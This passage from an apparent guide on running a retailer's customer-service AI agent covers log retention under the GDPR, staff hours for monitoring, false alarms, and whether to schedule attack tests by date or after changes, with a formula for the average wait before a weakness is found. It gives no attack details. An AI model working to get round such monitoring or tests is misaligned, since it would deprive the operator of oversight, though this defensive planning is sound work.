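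The company also has to decide how long to keep its logs. It could keep usage metadata for six months and the text of conversations for 30 days. Customers' messages contain addresses, complaints and sometimes card numbers, and the GDPR doesn't allow a company to keep personal data for longer than necessary. Staff could save the text of suspicious conversations for longer, but once the others are deleted, they can't search them for a newly discovered attack.

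### What the calendar costs in staff time

The hours depend on the company, but a rough estimate for this one is possible:

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily alerts | 15 minutes, 365 days | 91 |
| Weekly review | 2 hours | 104 |
| Model changes | 4 changes, 16 hours each | 64 |
| Changes to instructions or tools | 20 changes, 2 hours each | 40 |
| Outside attack test | Preparation and repairs | 40 |
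| Incident rehearsal | 4 people, 4 hours each | 16 |
| Total | | 355 |

This takes about a fifth of a full-time job, not counting the outside testers' fee and software setup. A company of 300 probably has the staff and budget for it, but a company of ten may not, and would do better to give its agent fewer permissions than to adopt a schedule it can't follow.

False alarms could easily double the time monitoring takes. If the detectors raise two a day and each takes half an hour to investigate, that adds 365 hours a year, more than everything else in the table combined. Eliminating one false alarm a day would save about 180 hours a year, while dropping the weekly review would save only 104, so an operator short of time should reduce false alarms before cutting reviews.

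Automatic attack tests reduce the staff time each change takes, but someone still has to decide whether a successful attack matters and what to do about it. The company should also budget for the tests' own model use and give them a separate API key, because a large test on a shared key could look like a theft or hide a real one.

### Testing by date or by event

Testing after each change can find a weakness before customers or attackers do, and when a test fails, the cause is probably the latest change. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so a retailer that adopted each one but tested once a year would have run at least two of them untested. The Italian institute's results for Fable 5.1 suggest that this would be risky.

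An operator can't schedule a test in response to a change it doesn't know about, such as a new attack method, an unannounced update or a gradual shift in use. Tests on fixed dates can find the resulting weaknesses, though not immediately.

The average wait is easy to estimate. Suppose the operator tests every T days and each test has a chance c of finding a particular weakness. If the weakness appears at a random time, the next test is T/2 days away on average. Each test that misses it adds another T days, and there are (1 − c)/c misses on average. The expected wait is therefore

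T/2 + T × (1 − c)/c = T × (1/c − 1/2)

Frequent tests can find weaknesses sooner than a rare test, even if each one catches fewer of them. With a yearly test that finds 80% of weaknesses, the average wait until a weakness is found is 274 days. The wait falls to 182 days with a quarterly test that finds 40%, and to about 135 days with a monthly test that finds 20%.

The formula assumes that each test gives the operator a fresh chance to find a working attack, so the quarterly and monthly tests must include new attacks instead of replaying the same list. A yearly test by skilled outsiders is also more likely to find complicated attacks that a short test would miss every time.

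Scheduled tests can't replace log monitoring, because even 135 days is a long time to leave a serious weakness open. If an attacker finds the weakness before the next test, an alarm on refunds might go off within hours.

The retailer can combine the two approaches by testing before each known change and setting a maximum gap for quiet periods. If three months pass without a change, it runs the full set with new attacks added. Some events outside the company should also trigger a test, such as a published attack on a similar assistant or a sudden rise in the length of customers' messages. A short test is enough for less important events, because staff would soon stop reporting spelling corrections to the assistant's instructions if each one led to two days of work.

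The outside test can follow the same rule. If the retailer always books it for March and replaces its model in April, then for most of the year the report describes a system no longer in use. The retailer could instead schedule the test just before the first major change, and wait no more than twelve months between tests.
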